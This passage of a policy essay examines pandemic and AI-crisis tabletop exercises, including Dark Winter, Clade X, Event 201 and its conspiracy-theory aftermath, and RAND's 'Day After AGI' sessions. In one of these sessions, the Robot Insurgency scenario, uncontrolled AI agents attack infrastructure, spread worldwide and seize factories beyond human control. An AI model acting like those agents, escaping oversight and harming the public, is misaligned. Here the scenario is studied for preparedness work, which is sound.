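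Dark Winter came closest to describing a method of attack. O'Toole's notes for the first evening contain a guess at the general type of equipment the attackers had used, and a later memo includes remarks on how people could obtain other dangerous agents. Neither passage gave instructions, and the organisers could have removed both without changing the exercise, because no decision on the players' agenda depended on them.

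### Dividing 12 million doses without knowing how the attack was done

The first big decision in Dark Winter was how to divide 12 million doses of vaccine among the states. This decision is a good test of the claim that senior officials seldom need to know the method, because the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense contains the figures that the players had.

The council first had to consider timing. It met on 9 December, and the attack had probably taken place on 1 December. The vaccine worked only within about three or four days of exposure, so it was too late for anyone infected in the attack itself, but it could still save people whom the first patients were now infecting. Someone exposed to a patient on 9 December needed a dose by about 13 December, which was a reason to send vaccine quickly to the states with cases. But symptoms took 9 to 17 days to appear, so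 infected travellers could fall ill in other states for some time, and that was a reason to keep some vaccine in reserve.

The players also needed to know how fast the disease was spreading. The organisers later assumed that each patient had 100 contacts to trace, so the 50 confirmed and suspected cases of 9 December meant about 5,000 people to vaccinate, a tiny share of the stock. The 2,000 cases of 15 December meant 200,000 people, and the 16,000 cases of 22 December meant 1.6 million. Vaccinating contacts takes few doses at the start but soon becomes impractical, mainly because nobody can find so many people in time.

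Finally, the vaccine was dangerous. O'Toole warned that as many as one person in 5,000 might have a serious or even fatal reaction. At that rate, using all 12 million of the government's doses would have caused about 2,400 such reactions. That risk is a strong reason not to vaccinate whole cities that the disease might never reach, but a weak reason not to vaccinate a city with an outbreak.

None of these calculations would change if the players learned how the attackers had grown the virus. The plan would be useless if somebody had altered the virus so that the vaccine no longer worked, and at the last meeting the organisers did list vaccine failure among the possible reasons for the new cases. But even then, the players would not have needed to know what the alteration was, only that the vaccine had failed, which doctors could tell them from the patients.

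The attackers' capability mattered more, because a president who thinks they have enough virus for another attack should hold back more doses than one who thinks they have used it all. The organisers told the players that they could not rule out further attacks, so the size of the reserve depended partly on a guess about what the attackers could still do.

### Where officials do need some of the method

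Defences against cyberattacks are often more specific than a vaccine, which works the same way however the disease arrived. In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, players wanted to shut down the machines and infrastructure most at risk but did not know which these were, so they relied instead on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs to be able to find out quickly which weakness an attack has exploited and how many other systems share it.

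This is a limited exception. The players needed a list of systems to disconnect, which they could have used without understanding the flaw. Only the technical staff who draw up the list need to understand it. An exercise for ministers can therefore leave out the method and supply the list, or withhold the list to show that nobody in government could produce it. An exercise for the staff of a cybersecurity agency would probably need much more detail.

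Some "Day After" sessions end by discussing prevention, which is harder because the right policy depends on which step the attackers could not have managed without AI. If they needed AI's help to design the virus, a government might restrict certain models. If AI only saved them time, it might do better to watch the groups that have the necessary skills. The Viral Uplift players disagreed about which policy to choose, and could not have settled the question from a death toll.

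However, players can discuss prevention knowing only the general category of the method. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, an exercise run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, featured an extremist group that engineered a virus with the help of AI. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) names the kinds of AI tool that the fictional group used and describes their ordinary scientific uses. These details let the players discuss which tools need safeguards and what medicine would lose if governments restricted them. They go beyond what Dark Winter's players knew about their attackers' laboratory work, but fall far short of instructions for making a virus.

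### Whether players can judge if the threat is plausible

The case against leaving out the method is that players, like the sceptical museum trustee, cannot check the assumption on which everything else depends. For example, Shenk and colleagues report that players' recommendations in the Viral Uplift sessions depended partly on whether AI is "a force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats. Roughly, AI is a force multiplier if it makes people who could already build a biological weapon faster or more effective, and a game changer if it enables people who would otherwise have failed or makes new kinds of weapon possible.

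The scenario could not show whether AI had saved an expert team six months or made up for a team's lack of expertise, because the virus could infect the same number of people in either case. Finding out which is more realistic would require comparing what people of different skill levels can do with and without AI. Specialists disagree about such evidence, and Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing safety assessments place too much weight on hands-on experience as a barrier. Players who have seen only a map of infections lack the information to judge this dispute.

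Dark Winter's players had a similar problem, and it affected a decision about war. On the first evening, O'Toole told them that an attacker who had the virus would face no major technical problems in growing and spreading it, and a memo suggested that any well-funded terrorist group could do it with the right help. At the next meeting, the attorney general and the FBI director received an assessment that the work was far beyond any known terrorist group, so a state had almost certainly been involved. When the players discussed retaliation, their view of how hard the attack was influenced whom they suspected, but they had no technical evidence for choosing between the conflicting statements.

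Real intelligence is often contradictory too, so the organisers may have been right to include the conflict. But the conflict shows that the method can matter indirectly. Officials may not need to know the method to distribute vaccine, but they may still want someone they trust to have examined it before they accuse another country.

Shamir and colleagues report that the fictional government in the FlowGPT scenario had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks and had to rely on a developer with an interest in understating them. Players in any such exercise rely on its organisers in much the same way, and the organisers may have an interest in exaggerating the risks.

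### Briefers, closed sessions and sharing rules

The most common remedy is an expert who briefs the players and answers questions. In RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions, a specialist did this at the start of both turns. A good briefer can explain why an assumption is reasonable without explaining how to carry out the attack, for instance by saying which parts of it have already happened and which are speculative. But the organisers choose the briefer, and players cannot easily check the answers they doubt. Two briefers who disagreed would be a better safeguard, especially on disputed questions such as what AI adds to biological risk.

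Organisers can also put specialists among the players. The 14 participants in Munich included the chief executive of a company that makes synthetic DNA, one of its biosecurity scientists, and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Severance and colleagues report as their first finding that the scenario was plausible and that technical experts found it deeply concerning. This is stronger evidence than the same judgement from retired politicians. Still, the organisers had chosen the experts, and "plausible" may mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. The fictional attackers also had plenty of money and included trained virologists, so the finding does not show whether AI could help people without such skills do the same, which is the more disputed claim.

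FlowGPT's designers based their scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a published assessment of the evidence, so a sceptical official can look up the assumptions after the session. Organisers of cyber exercises could also show players a real discovery that threatens no system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such discoveries by an AI model in some detail. These would give players evidence of what AI can do, though a harmless equivalent in biology would be much harder to find.

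A briefer can say more in a closed session. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency gives the players' professional backgrounds but not their names, which presumably also makes it easier for serving officials to admit what their agencies cannot do. By contrast, nearly 150 guests attended Clade X and anyone could watch it on Facebook, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page, so the designers had to treat everything they told the players as public. An exercise meant for a wide audience therefore cannot offer much technical proof.

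A closed door does not stop people from talking afterwards, and for that organisers need sharing rules. The best known in cybersecurity is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender puts on information to say how far it may travel:

- Red is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- Amber allows recipients to share it on a need-to-know basis within their own organisation and with its clients. A stricter version excludes the clients.
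- Green allows them to share it with their wider professional community, but not publicly.
- Clear sets no limit.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses this protocol in its work with companies. It has also held a four-hour AI exercise for more than 50 specialists from government and industry. CISA's fact sheet on its AI playbook mentions the protocol along with the protections for shared information in a 2015 law (CISA, 2025). Companies have good reasons to want both, since an honest account of how an attack on a company's systems worked could help other attackers and embarrass the company.

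The labels would suit a tabletop exercise well because different parts of a scenario can have different labels. Organisers could publish the consequences, share the evidence for the capability with participants' organisations under amber, and mark anything about the method red or leave it out. However, the protocol is a convention with no legal force of its own, and it works only if recipients follow it. Even a small chance of a leak may be too much for information that could help cause a pandemic.

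### The risk of announcing that a capability exists

Even a scenario that describes no method can lead an attacker to think an attack is worth trying. Suppose a criminal group believes that a certain attack, if it is possible at all, would bring in ten times what it costs to attempt. If the group thinks there is a 5% chance that the attack is possible, the expected return is half the cost, so trying isn't worthwhile. If a credible warning raises that estimate to 20%, the expected return is twice the cost, and the group has a reason to look for a method even though the warning didn't describe one. Something similar happens in the Viral Uplift scenario, where the first virus escapes and states and other groups then race to acquire weapons like it.

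For most exercises this risk is probably small. Readers know that the story is fictional, and the possibility of AI-enabled cyberattacks or engineered viruses is already widely known. The danger is greater if the organisers base a scenario on an unpublished discovery or name a weakness that few people have thought about. Anything that makes the capability more believable to officials will also make it more believable to everyone else who hears of it. The Johns Hopkins centre's notice that the inputs to Clade X's model were fictional reduces this danger but also makes the warning less convincing.

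The same trade-off applies to real warnings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. It supported a faster move to newer standards, which companies can make without knowing what the weaknesses are. However, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed warnings earlier that week had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was.

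The officials who played the FlowGPT scenario also had to decide how to warn people. They found it more useful to give specific, practical information to those most exposed than to issue a broad warning or say nothing.

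## Clade X and Event 201: exercises staged for the public as well as for officials

Dark Winter's players met in front of a few dozen observers, and most people heard of the exercise only afterwards. In 2018 and 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, then directed by Dark Winter co-designer Thomas Inglesby, ran two exercises that anyone could follow online. The centre wanted to educate senior leaders, specialists and the general public. A broadcast also reaches viewers the organisers did not choose, who may first see the exercise months later in someone else's video.

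### Ten advisers and an absent president

Clade X took place in the ballroom of a Washington hotel on 15 May 2018. Ten players advised a fictional president about a new respiratory disease. Inglesby played the national security adviser, and Tara O'Toole, another of Dark Winter's designers, played the secretary of homeland security. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in Dark Winter in 2001. Susan Brooks, a Republican from Indiana and the only serving member of Congress among the players, played herself.

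*This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* (Sun, 2018) describes the exercise for *Washington Post* readers. The players had to decide whether to ban flights from Germany and Venezuela, where the outbreaks began, whether to send troops to help Jordan, and who should get a vaccine first if one arrived. The president stayed offstage and repeatedly overrode their advice for short-term political reasons, which let the organisers keep to their planned scenario whatever the players recommended. In Dark Winter, by contrast, Sam Nunn had played the president at the table.

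The audience of about 150 included people from the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress. They groaned when the players learned that the virus had reached Bethesda, where the terrorists hoped to cripple the National Institutes of Health. The players agreed that one senior official with access to the president should coordinate the response. Some in the audience noted that the White House official responsible for pandemics had left a week earlier, and that John Bolton, the real national security adviser, had broken up that official's team in a reorganisation.

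In the scenario, 150 million people had died after 20 months without a vaccine, 15 million of them in the United States. Inglesby told Sun that the designers "didn't want to have a Disney ending".

That same day the centre presented six policy goals for the United States, which it set out in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018):

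- develop vaccines and drugs for new germs within months instead of years
- lead a strong and lasting system of global health security
- build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic
- plan how to use all of the country's hospitals and health workers in a catastrophe
- adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks
- prepare national security officials for outbreaks of disease

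The centre had evidently chosen these goals before anyone played, because it planned to spend the following weeks drawing lessons from the players' unscripted discussions. The goals may well be sensible, but the exercise illustrated them without testing them.

Some news outlets presented the scenario as a forecast. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of media coverage, Fox News, *The Week* and the *Daily Mail* all ran headlines with a death toll of 900 million. The *Mail* presented this as a warning from experts about what a flu-like virus could do if it began to spread tomorrow. At the scenario's fatality rate of 10%, 900 million deaths would require nine billion infections, more than the number of people then alive.

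### Shorter versions for Congress

On 17 July 2018 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and its partners held another version of Clade X for congressional staff from several committees. According to NTI, the disease also broke out in Niger in this version, and the staff had to discuss cooperation with other governments, the deployment of experts and the money needed for a response.

On 28 January 2019 Inglesby led another version for a commission on health security at CSIS, the institute behind the idea for Dark Winter. Senator Todd Young and Representatives Susan Brooks and Ami Bera played, as did two serving health officials, including Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for preparedness. According to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019), much of the discussion afterwards was about multi-year funding for preparedness and the need for Congress to renew the Pandemic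 and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, a law on readiness for health emergencies.

These players, unlike most of those in May, could vote on such a law. But they already supported the cause, whereas Dark Winter's organisers had wanted to reach doubtful officials. The three legislators had already joined a commission on health security, and Brooks worked on biodefence in the House and had played in the original exercise. The session may have given them better arguments.

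### A board to manage a fictional coronavirus

The centre held Event 201 at the Pierre hotel in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as co-hosts. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, paid for it, as it had for Clade X. Roughly 200 epidemics occur around the world each year, and the name Event 201 refers to an additional one that would become a severe pandemic.

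Event 201 was the centre's first exercise to concentrate on economic damage, so it needed different players. Fifteen people from business, government and public health formed a board that recommended what governments and companies should do. They included George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, Stephen Redd, a deputy director of its American counterpart, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. Others came from Marriott, Lufthansa, UPS and Johnson & Johnson. Chris Elias represented the Gates Foundation, one of the exercise's hosts.

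The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes a new coronavirus that passes from bats to pigs and then to farmers in Brazil. It resembles the virus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), but people with mild symptoms spread it more easily. Once it reaches the crowded poor districts of South American cities, cases double every week, rising a thousandfold in ten weeks. Travellers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. Some countries control it at first, but new cases keep arriving from abroad. No vaccine is available in the first year, and after 18 months 65 million people have died.

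The exercise lasted three and a half hours. The board watched recorded news broadcasts, heard briefings from staff and discussed four topics in turn: medical supplies such as vaccines and drugs, travel and trade, finance, and communication with the public.

About 130 guests watched Event 201 in person. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019), the livestream was to carry the videos and briefings but not the players' discussions, during which online viewers would hold their own discussion. If the broadcast followed this plan, online viewers saw the frightening part of the exercise live but did not see the players work out what to do. The centre posted the players' discussions later.

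### Seven recommendations that came too late

The three hosts made seven recommendations:

1. Governments and companies should plan now for how to use corporate logistics, distribution and social media in a pandemic.
2. Countries should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, and share them fairly.
3. Governments and transport companies should keep travel and trade going.
4. Governments should pay for the capacity to develop and manufacture vaccines, treatments and tests quickly.
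5. Businesses should recognise what a pandemic would cost them and press for better preparedness.
6. International organisations should work to reduce the economic damage, including with emergency finance.
7. Governments and media companies should develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic.

Nobody acted on this list before Covid-19, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) did not release it until 17 January 2020, when the outbreak in Wuhan was already under way. Footnotes in the full text show that sources were still being consulted on 5 December 2019.

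The players had only about two months to act on what they heard in October. The first recommendation alone involved negotiating agreements with companies, which the hosts expected to be legally complex. *Annual Report 2019* (Miller, 2020), the centre's review of its year, lists the recommendations but doesn't describe anyone acting on them. Event 201 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether such exercises improve readiness, since even a brilliant one could not have had much effect in that time.

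Some of its advice was also wrong. A year later Eric Toner, who led the exercise, told Gizmodo that measures to slow the spread of Covid-19 had worked "much better than expected", though many governments gave up on them too soon. In the scenario, every country eventually lost control. He said the designers had expected governments to spread disinformation but had underestimated how much. They had been right about the need to stockpile medical supplies.

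### How the exercise became evidence of a plot

On 24 January 2020, a week after the recommendations came out, the conspiracy website InfoWars announced that the Gates Foundation and others had predicted up to 65 million deaths from a coronavirus. Journalists at FactCheck.org traced the claim in *New Coronavirus Wasn't 'Predicted' In Simulation*. The organisers replied the same day in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020). They said that they had made no prediction and had made this clear at the time, and that they were not now predicting 65 million deaths. They added that the numbers in their model did not resemble those of the new virus.

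Others soon went further, accusing the hosts of planning the pandemic and citing even the publicity as evidence. Two days before the exercise, the centre had tweeted that people who registered to watch online could win a stuffed toy microbe. Venezky (2020), in *These plushies do not ‘commemorate’ the 2019 Novel coronavirus strain*, examined a Facebook post of 27 January that showed the toys and suggested they might celebrate a virus that would make the organisers a fortune. The toy had been a mildly silly way to attract viewers in October, but by late January it looked callous.

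The accusation also became part of a dispute between the American and Chinese governments. When American officials blamed China for the pandemic, Beijing responded with questions that drew attention to the October exercise, according to the South China Morning Post. A text on the website of China Women's University described the fictional virus as so similar to the real one that readers should wonder whether this was a coincidence. The suspicion was odd, because the head of China's disease control agency had taken part in the exercise.

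### How far the claim spread

No survey seems to have measured belief in the claim about Event 201 itself, but the wider theory that powerful people planned the pandemic became very well known. *A look at the Americans who believe there is some truth* (Schaeffer, 2020) reports on a June 2020 survey of 9,654 American adults, in which 71% had heard the theory and 25% thought it definitely or probably true. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to have heard it, but 34% of Republicans and Republican leaners saw some truth in it, compared with 18% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

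Event 201 probably owed much of its notoriety to one of its hosts, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Axios' *The coronavirus conspiracy news cycle* (2020) reported that in May 2020 the "plandemic" theory was still much smaller online than the theories about Bill Gates. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists the 2019 pandemic simulations among several possible origins of the Gates theory, along with a 2015 talk in which Gates warned of a viral outbreak.

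Films and hashtags then spread the idea further. The first *Plandemic* film had more than 8 million views in a week. Its sequel, released in August 2020, opens with a montage from Event 201. The Quint reported that the sequel spread less widely, as Facebook blocked links to it and Twitter limited its reach. Scimex's *Hashtag plandemic* summarises a study that counted 227,067 original English tweets with the hashtags "plandemic" or "scamdemic", from more than 40,000 users. Twitter had suspended one in five of those users by January 2021. Some of the others may have been mocking the hashtags.

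The claim has lasted for years. The rapper Pitbull suggested in 2020 that Event 201 had been a rehearsal, and PolitiFact was still correcting the claim in August 2022. *Pandemic Simulation Does NOT Prove Bill Gates Had Advance Knowledge* (2023), published on Lead Stories' Hungarian edition, addressed a ten-minute TikTok video.

### What the fact-checkers found

Fact-checkers found no evidence that anyone involved knew of the new virus in October 2019. Science Feedback's *Event 201 isn’t evidence that authorities knew or planned the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) explains why a coronavirus was an obvious choice for a scenario. SARS, caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, had killed 774 people in 2003, and scientists knew that bats carried many related viruses.

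The timing of Event 201 is striking only if one ignores all the other exercises. Nobody released smallpox after Dark Winter, and no engineered virus followed Clade X. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* makes the same point about earlier exercises by these and other organisations. If organisers keep rehearsing for the threats they consider most likely, one of the exercises will eventually come shortly before a real event of the same kind.

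The organisers' other defence, that their virus was unlike the real one, is weaker. The fictional outbreak began on Brazilian pig farms and the real one in Wuhan, and the death tolls differed. But both viruses spread through people with mild symptoms, and both outbreaks brought disinformation and shortages. *Gizmodo*'s reporter, who had attended the exercise, called its broad outlines "uncannily accurate". A good scenario should resemble the next crisis. Organisers who deny the resemblance give up the best evidence that they understood the threat and invite critics to list the similarities. They would have done better to say that specialists had expected something like this for years.

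### What happened to the organisers and the practice

The centre kept running exercises after the backlash. In October 2022 it held Catastrophic Contagion in Brussels with the World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation. People on social media promptly accused it of planning another pandemic for 2025, and by May 2023 PolitiFact described such accusations as a claim that had recurred since March 2020. In January 2024 an Instagram video made the same charge about a written scenario that the centre had published in 2017. Science Feedback points out that this document was never a tabletop exercise.

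The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security now also puts its "fictional" notice at the top of its Event 201 and *Tabletop Exercises* pages. The centre received its largest known grant of that period, $19.1 million over three years from the Open Philanthropy Project, in the same month as Event 201, before the backlash could affect it.

The more serious consequence may be political. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccination, cited Event 201 in an interview with the comedian Theo Von as evidence that officials already knew about Covid-19. In February 2025 he became US health secretary, in charge of the department whose officials had played in Event 201 and in the CSIS session. Event 201 was at most a small part of the distrust he drew on, but an exercise meant to bring officials and the public closer to the specialists had given their opponents material to use against them.

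### Open and closed exercises

Openness has advantages. The centre published the models behind Clade X and Event 201, so outsiders could check the kind of assumptions that even Dark Winter's players never saw. It also published slides and fact sheets that teachers and health departments can reuse. When the accusations began, fact-checkers could send readers to the videos. The British government, by contrast, did not disclose a 2016 exercise about another coronavirus until October 2021. If word of it had leaked early in the pandemic, officials would have had no public material to cite, and some people might have taken the secrecy as proof of wrongdoing.

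It is less clear that a broadcast teaches the public much. The centre counted more than 142,000 visitors to its whole website in 2019, while the first *Plandemic* film reached millions of people within days. Many people must have first heard of Event 201 from someone using it to accuse its hosts. At Clade X, Hamburg had warned that in a crisis one item in the media "can suddenly mushroom" and derail the work of scientists, which is roughly what happened to Event 201.

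An audience probably also makes players less candid. The police officers who first learned of one of their duties during Dausey and colleagues' exercises are unlikely to have wanted to do so on Facebook. An airline manager at Event 201 had similar reasons not to say on camera which routes the company would abandon first. This effect is hard to measure. The versions of Clade X had audiences of different sizes, but their players and session lengths also differed, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the audience.

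Organisers could hold the discussion in private, then publish the assumptions, the names of the funders and an account of the decisions that leaves out who said what. The realistic news broadcasts need the most care, because anyone can share a clip without its context. Putting the word "fictional" on every frame would help more than a notice on a web page, because it would be harder to remove from a clip. The fuss over the 2017 document, whose title called it a "futuristic scenario", shows that neither measure will convince people who already suspect a plot.

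The broadcast seems to have added little as a warning to officials, because those who mattered most were in the room in May 2018 or played one of the shorter versions that the organisers brought to them. A public exercise makes more sense when the organisers need voters to support spending on a threat, though they should expect some viewers to mistake the fiction for a real plan.

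## Simulated cabinet meetings about AI crises

RAND's exercises on AI crises are small and closed, and the organisers repeat each scenario with different players, whereas the Johns Hopkins centre staged Event 201 once, for a large audience. The organisers call the format "Day After AGI", a name that refers to RAND's nuclear exercises of the early 1990s and to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The players typically act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments and agencies meet to agree on advice for the president.

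Smith and colleagues chose to rehearse crises because they doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly through rules made in advance. They argue that its effects could be very large and that nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through incidents that force officials to respond, which a government can at least plan for. Each scenario therefore combines an emergency with what they call a signpost on the way to much more powerful AI.

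The programme grew quickly. After the first report came out in October 2025, Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote that the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios in a year, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a session, that means about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which runs the exercises, now says it has held hundreds of simulations.

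### How RAND fits a crisis into two hours

RAND invites 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, who do not need to prepare. Each receives a cabinet-level post and represents that department's interests, but does not have to imitate anyone who has held the job. In some sessions there is no cabinet, and the players respond from their own experience.

The story is usually set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players are to assume that politics, technology and the weaknesses of computer systems are much as they are today, unless the scenario says otherwise. This saves a lot of explanation and prevents players from escaping a problem by supposing that someone has since invented a solution.

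In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. The organisers give the players courses of action to start from, presented as the work of the players' fictional staffs.

The players then receive and discuss a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually got worse, and the facilitator asks what they now think of their first decisions. Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which the players return to the time before the crisis. Millot and colleagues had made this a standard step in 1993.

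Two hours leaves little time to examine a proposal after someone has made it. The largest Robot Insurgency group had 14 players, so each could have spoken for less than nine minutes on average, even if nobody had briefed them. In the 1950s, RAND's social scientists kept their players busy for a month. Smith and colleagues chose the short format so that they could repeat it with many kinds of people, and a former deputy secretary is presumably also easier to recruit for two hours than for two days.

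A notetaker records the discussion, including needs that it implied but nobody stated. RAND analysts who watched the session then sort the findings from the notes under three headings: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgements on which the players' recommendations depended, such as who was behind an attack. Capabilities are things the players wished the government already had, and playbooks are plans they wished somebody had already written.

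For example, the Robot Insurgency players were unsure which machines to switch off. From this, the analysts derived two key issues: what options exist for shutting down particular systems, and which infrastructure to unplug first. They also derived a capability, shutting down specific machines in cooperation with the companies that make and run them, and a playbook for doing this without catastrophic effects on residents. This one problem accounts for four of the report's 19 main headings for issues, capabilities and playbooks, so the number of headings is a poor guide to how many separate gaps the players found.

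### A cyberattack without a known attacker

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency with four groups over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026, closer to the present than usual. It opens with a massive cyberattack on machines that act in the physical world: driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that controls water and power supplies. In Los Angeles 26 people have died, there are disruptions across the United States, and according to an intelligence assessment, similar attacks have occurred worldwide. The government is struggling to find out who is responsible. Its options include shutting down digital systems and taking military action against states that may be involved.

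All four groups discussed who had probably done it, and they favoured a different response to each suspect.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | A forceful answer to an act of war, meant to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable member |
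| Uncontrolled AI agents | Rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players could not both fight China and enlist its help, and a compromise would not help much. If they thought there was an even chance that China was responsible, they could recommend a small mobilisation and a cautious offer to cooperate. But the mobilisation might be too weak to deter China and still provocative enough to make it refuse the offer. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because AI agents would keep spreading in the meantime.

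Players in other exercises have had similar trouble identifying attackers. Emily Harding and colleagues at CSIS ran wargames about deadly cyberattacks and described them in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). In the scenarios about China and Russia, players did not retaliate quickly because they were unsure who had attacked. One said the group wanted to impose costs without escalating, but "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Molander and colleagues had already concluded from RAND's 1995 exercises on computer networks that the United States might not know who was attacking it, or even that it was under attack.

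The Robot Insurgency players therefore looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses and list three:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolate data centres that the attack may have compromised
- prepare to neutralise robots, drones and driverless vehicles that could become dangerous

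The name makes these measures sound slightly safer than they are. They do not depend on who the attacker is, but a government could still regret isolating a data centre that turned out to be clean, especially if a hospital relied on it. The players were aware of this and asked for estimates of the social and economic damage that emergency measures would cause, but nobody could provide them.

They also worried about further attacks in the coming days. When they could not rule out a second strike, they were more willing to act quickly at home and accept disruptive preventive measures, even though not knowing who had attacked was a reason to hold back abroad.

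### Switching off the machines

All four groups doubted that the government could shut down infected or vulnerable machines. It would need to know which machines were in use and then work with the companies that make, sell and operate them, many of them outside the United States. In two sessions that included backcasting, players discussed requiring manufacturers to build in shutdown switches. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, presumably because a machine under an attacker's control might ignore a command sent over the network. They also raised concerns about security and civil rights.

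The players of 1995 had been more sceptical. Molander and colleagues found broad agreement that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some players doubted it was even possible in a crisis. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because the earlier players were thinking about whole infrastructures during a war with Iran, while the later ones wanted to stop particular machines that might be killing people.

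The two sets of players largely agreed on backup systems. The 1995 players liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a basic set of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country functioning through a sophisticated attack. In 2025 all four groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. The need may have gone unmet for thirty years, or players who spend two hours watching infrastructure fail may always ask for backups.

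### When the attacker turns out to be nobody's

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. Nobody controls these agents, which have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have made no contact, and nobody knows what they want.

All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would now be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. A group that had recommended mobilising against China a week earlier would have had to reverse its position. Smith and colleagues do not say whether any group did so, because they report the players' reasoning but not each group's final recommendation to the president.

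All the groups also wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area and could also destroy the backup equipment the players wanted to rely on. The agents did not communicate, so the players asked for an analysis of the agents' motives and psychology. Without one, it was hard to judge whether anyone could talk to them.

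In one session, players noticed that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. This threatened almost every other option under discussion, because cooperating with allies, companies and China requires a working means of communication. The players wanted secure channels that would survive such an attack. An exercise can reveal a problem like this, but a group can also easily miss it. Smith and colleagues report it from only one of the four sessions.

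Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither settled the question. Some players wanted civilians to help, as in wartime civil defence, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In every session, at least some players argued that only AI could defend against future AI-enabled attacks, so they wanted a plan to keep developing defensive AI during the emergency. These arguments suggest that the scenario may not turn officials against AI development.

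Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. As in Dark Winter, the players therefore had little control over the outcome in the second turn. RAND mainly wanted to learn what the government should have done earlier, and the turn focused attention on that question.

### Moonshots and engineered viruses

RAND has published findings from other scenarios too. The table includes the three European sessions, which are described below.

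| Scenario | Sessions | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | About 60 to 96, at the usual group size | China starts a programme to build AGI within a year, then an American company says it has done so |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic, and others seek similar weapons |
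| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | 45 to 60 | Criminals exploit a government-backed model, then a freely available rival appears |

*Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario with no attack or deaths. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

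The players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. China's timetable implied a technical judgement about how close AGI was, and the American company had an obvious interest in exaggerating. The players also discussed how to speed up American companies and often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified government data.

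The players disagreed most about what would happen if China built AGI first. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China in a crisis. Players who worried more about the safety of the technology were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. How much time players thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI.

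The briefings could not settle these questions, and the players' recommendations followed from what they already believed about AGI. The same two briefings gave some players a reason to race and others a reason to negotiate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a vivid scenario will get officials to agree on the danger. Predd and colleagues do not report how many players changed their minds during a session, which would be the most useful thing to know.

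Shenk and colleagues report that players in the Viral Uplift sessions most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted stronger intelligence and counterintelligence, and monitoring of who was acquiring AI-enabled biological weapons. They debated when an adversary's programme would justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

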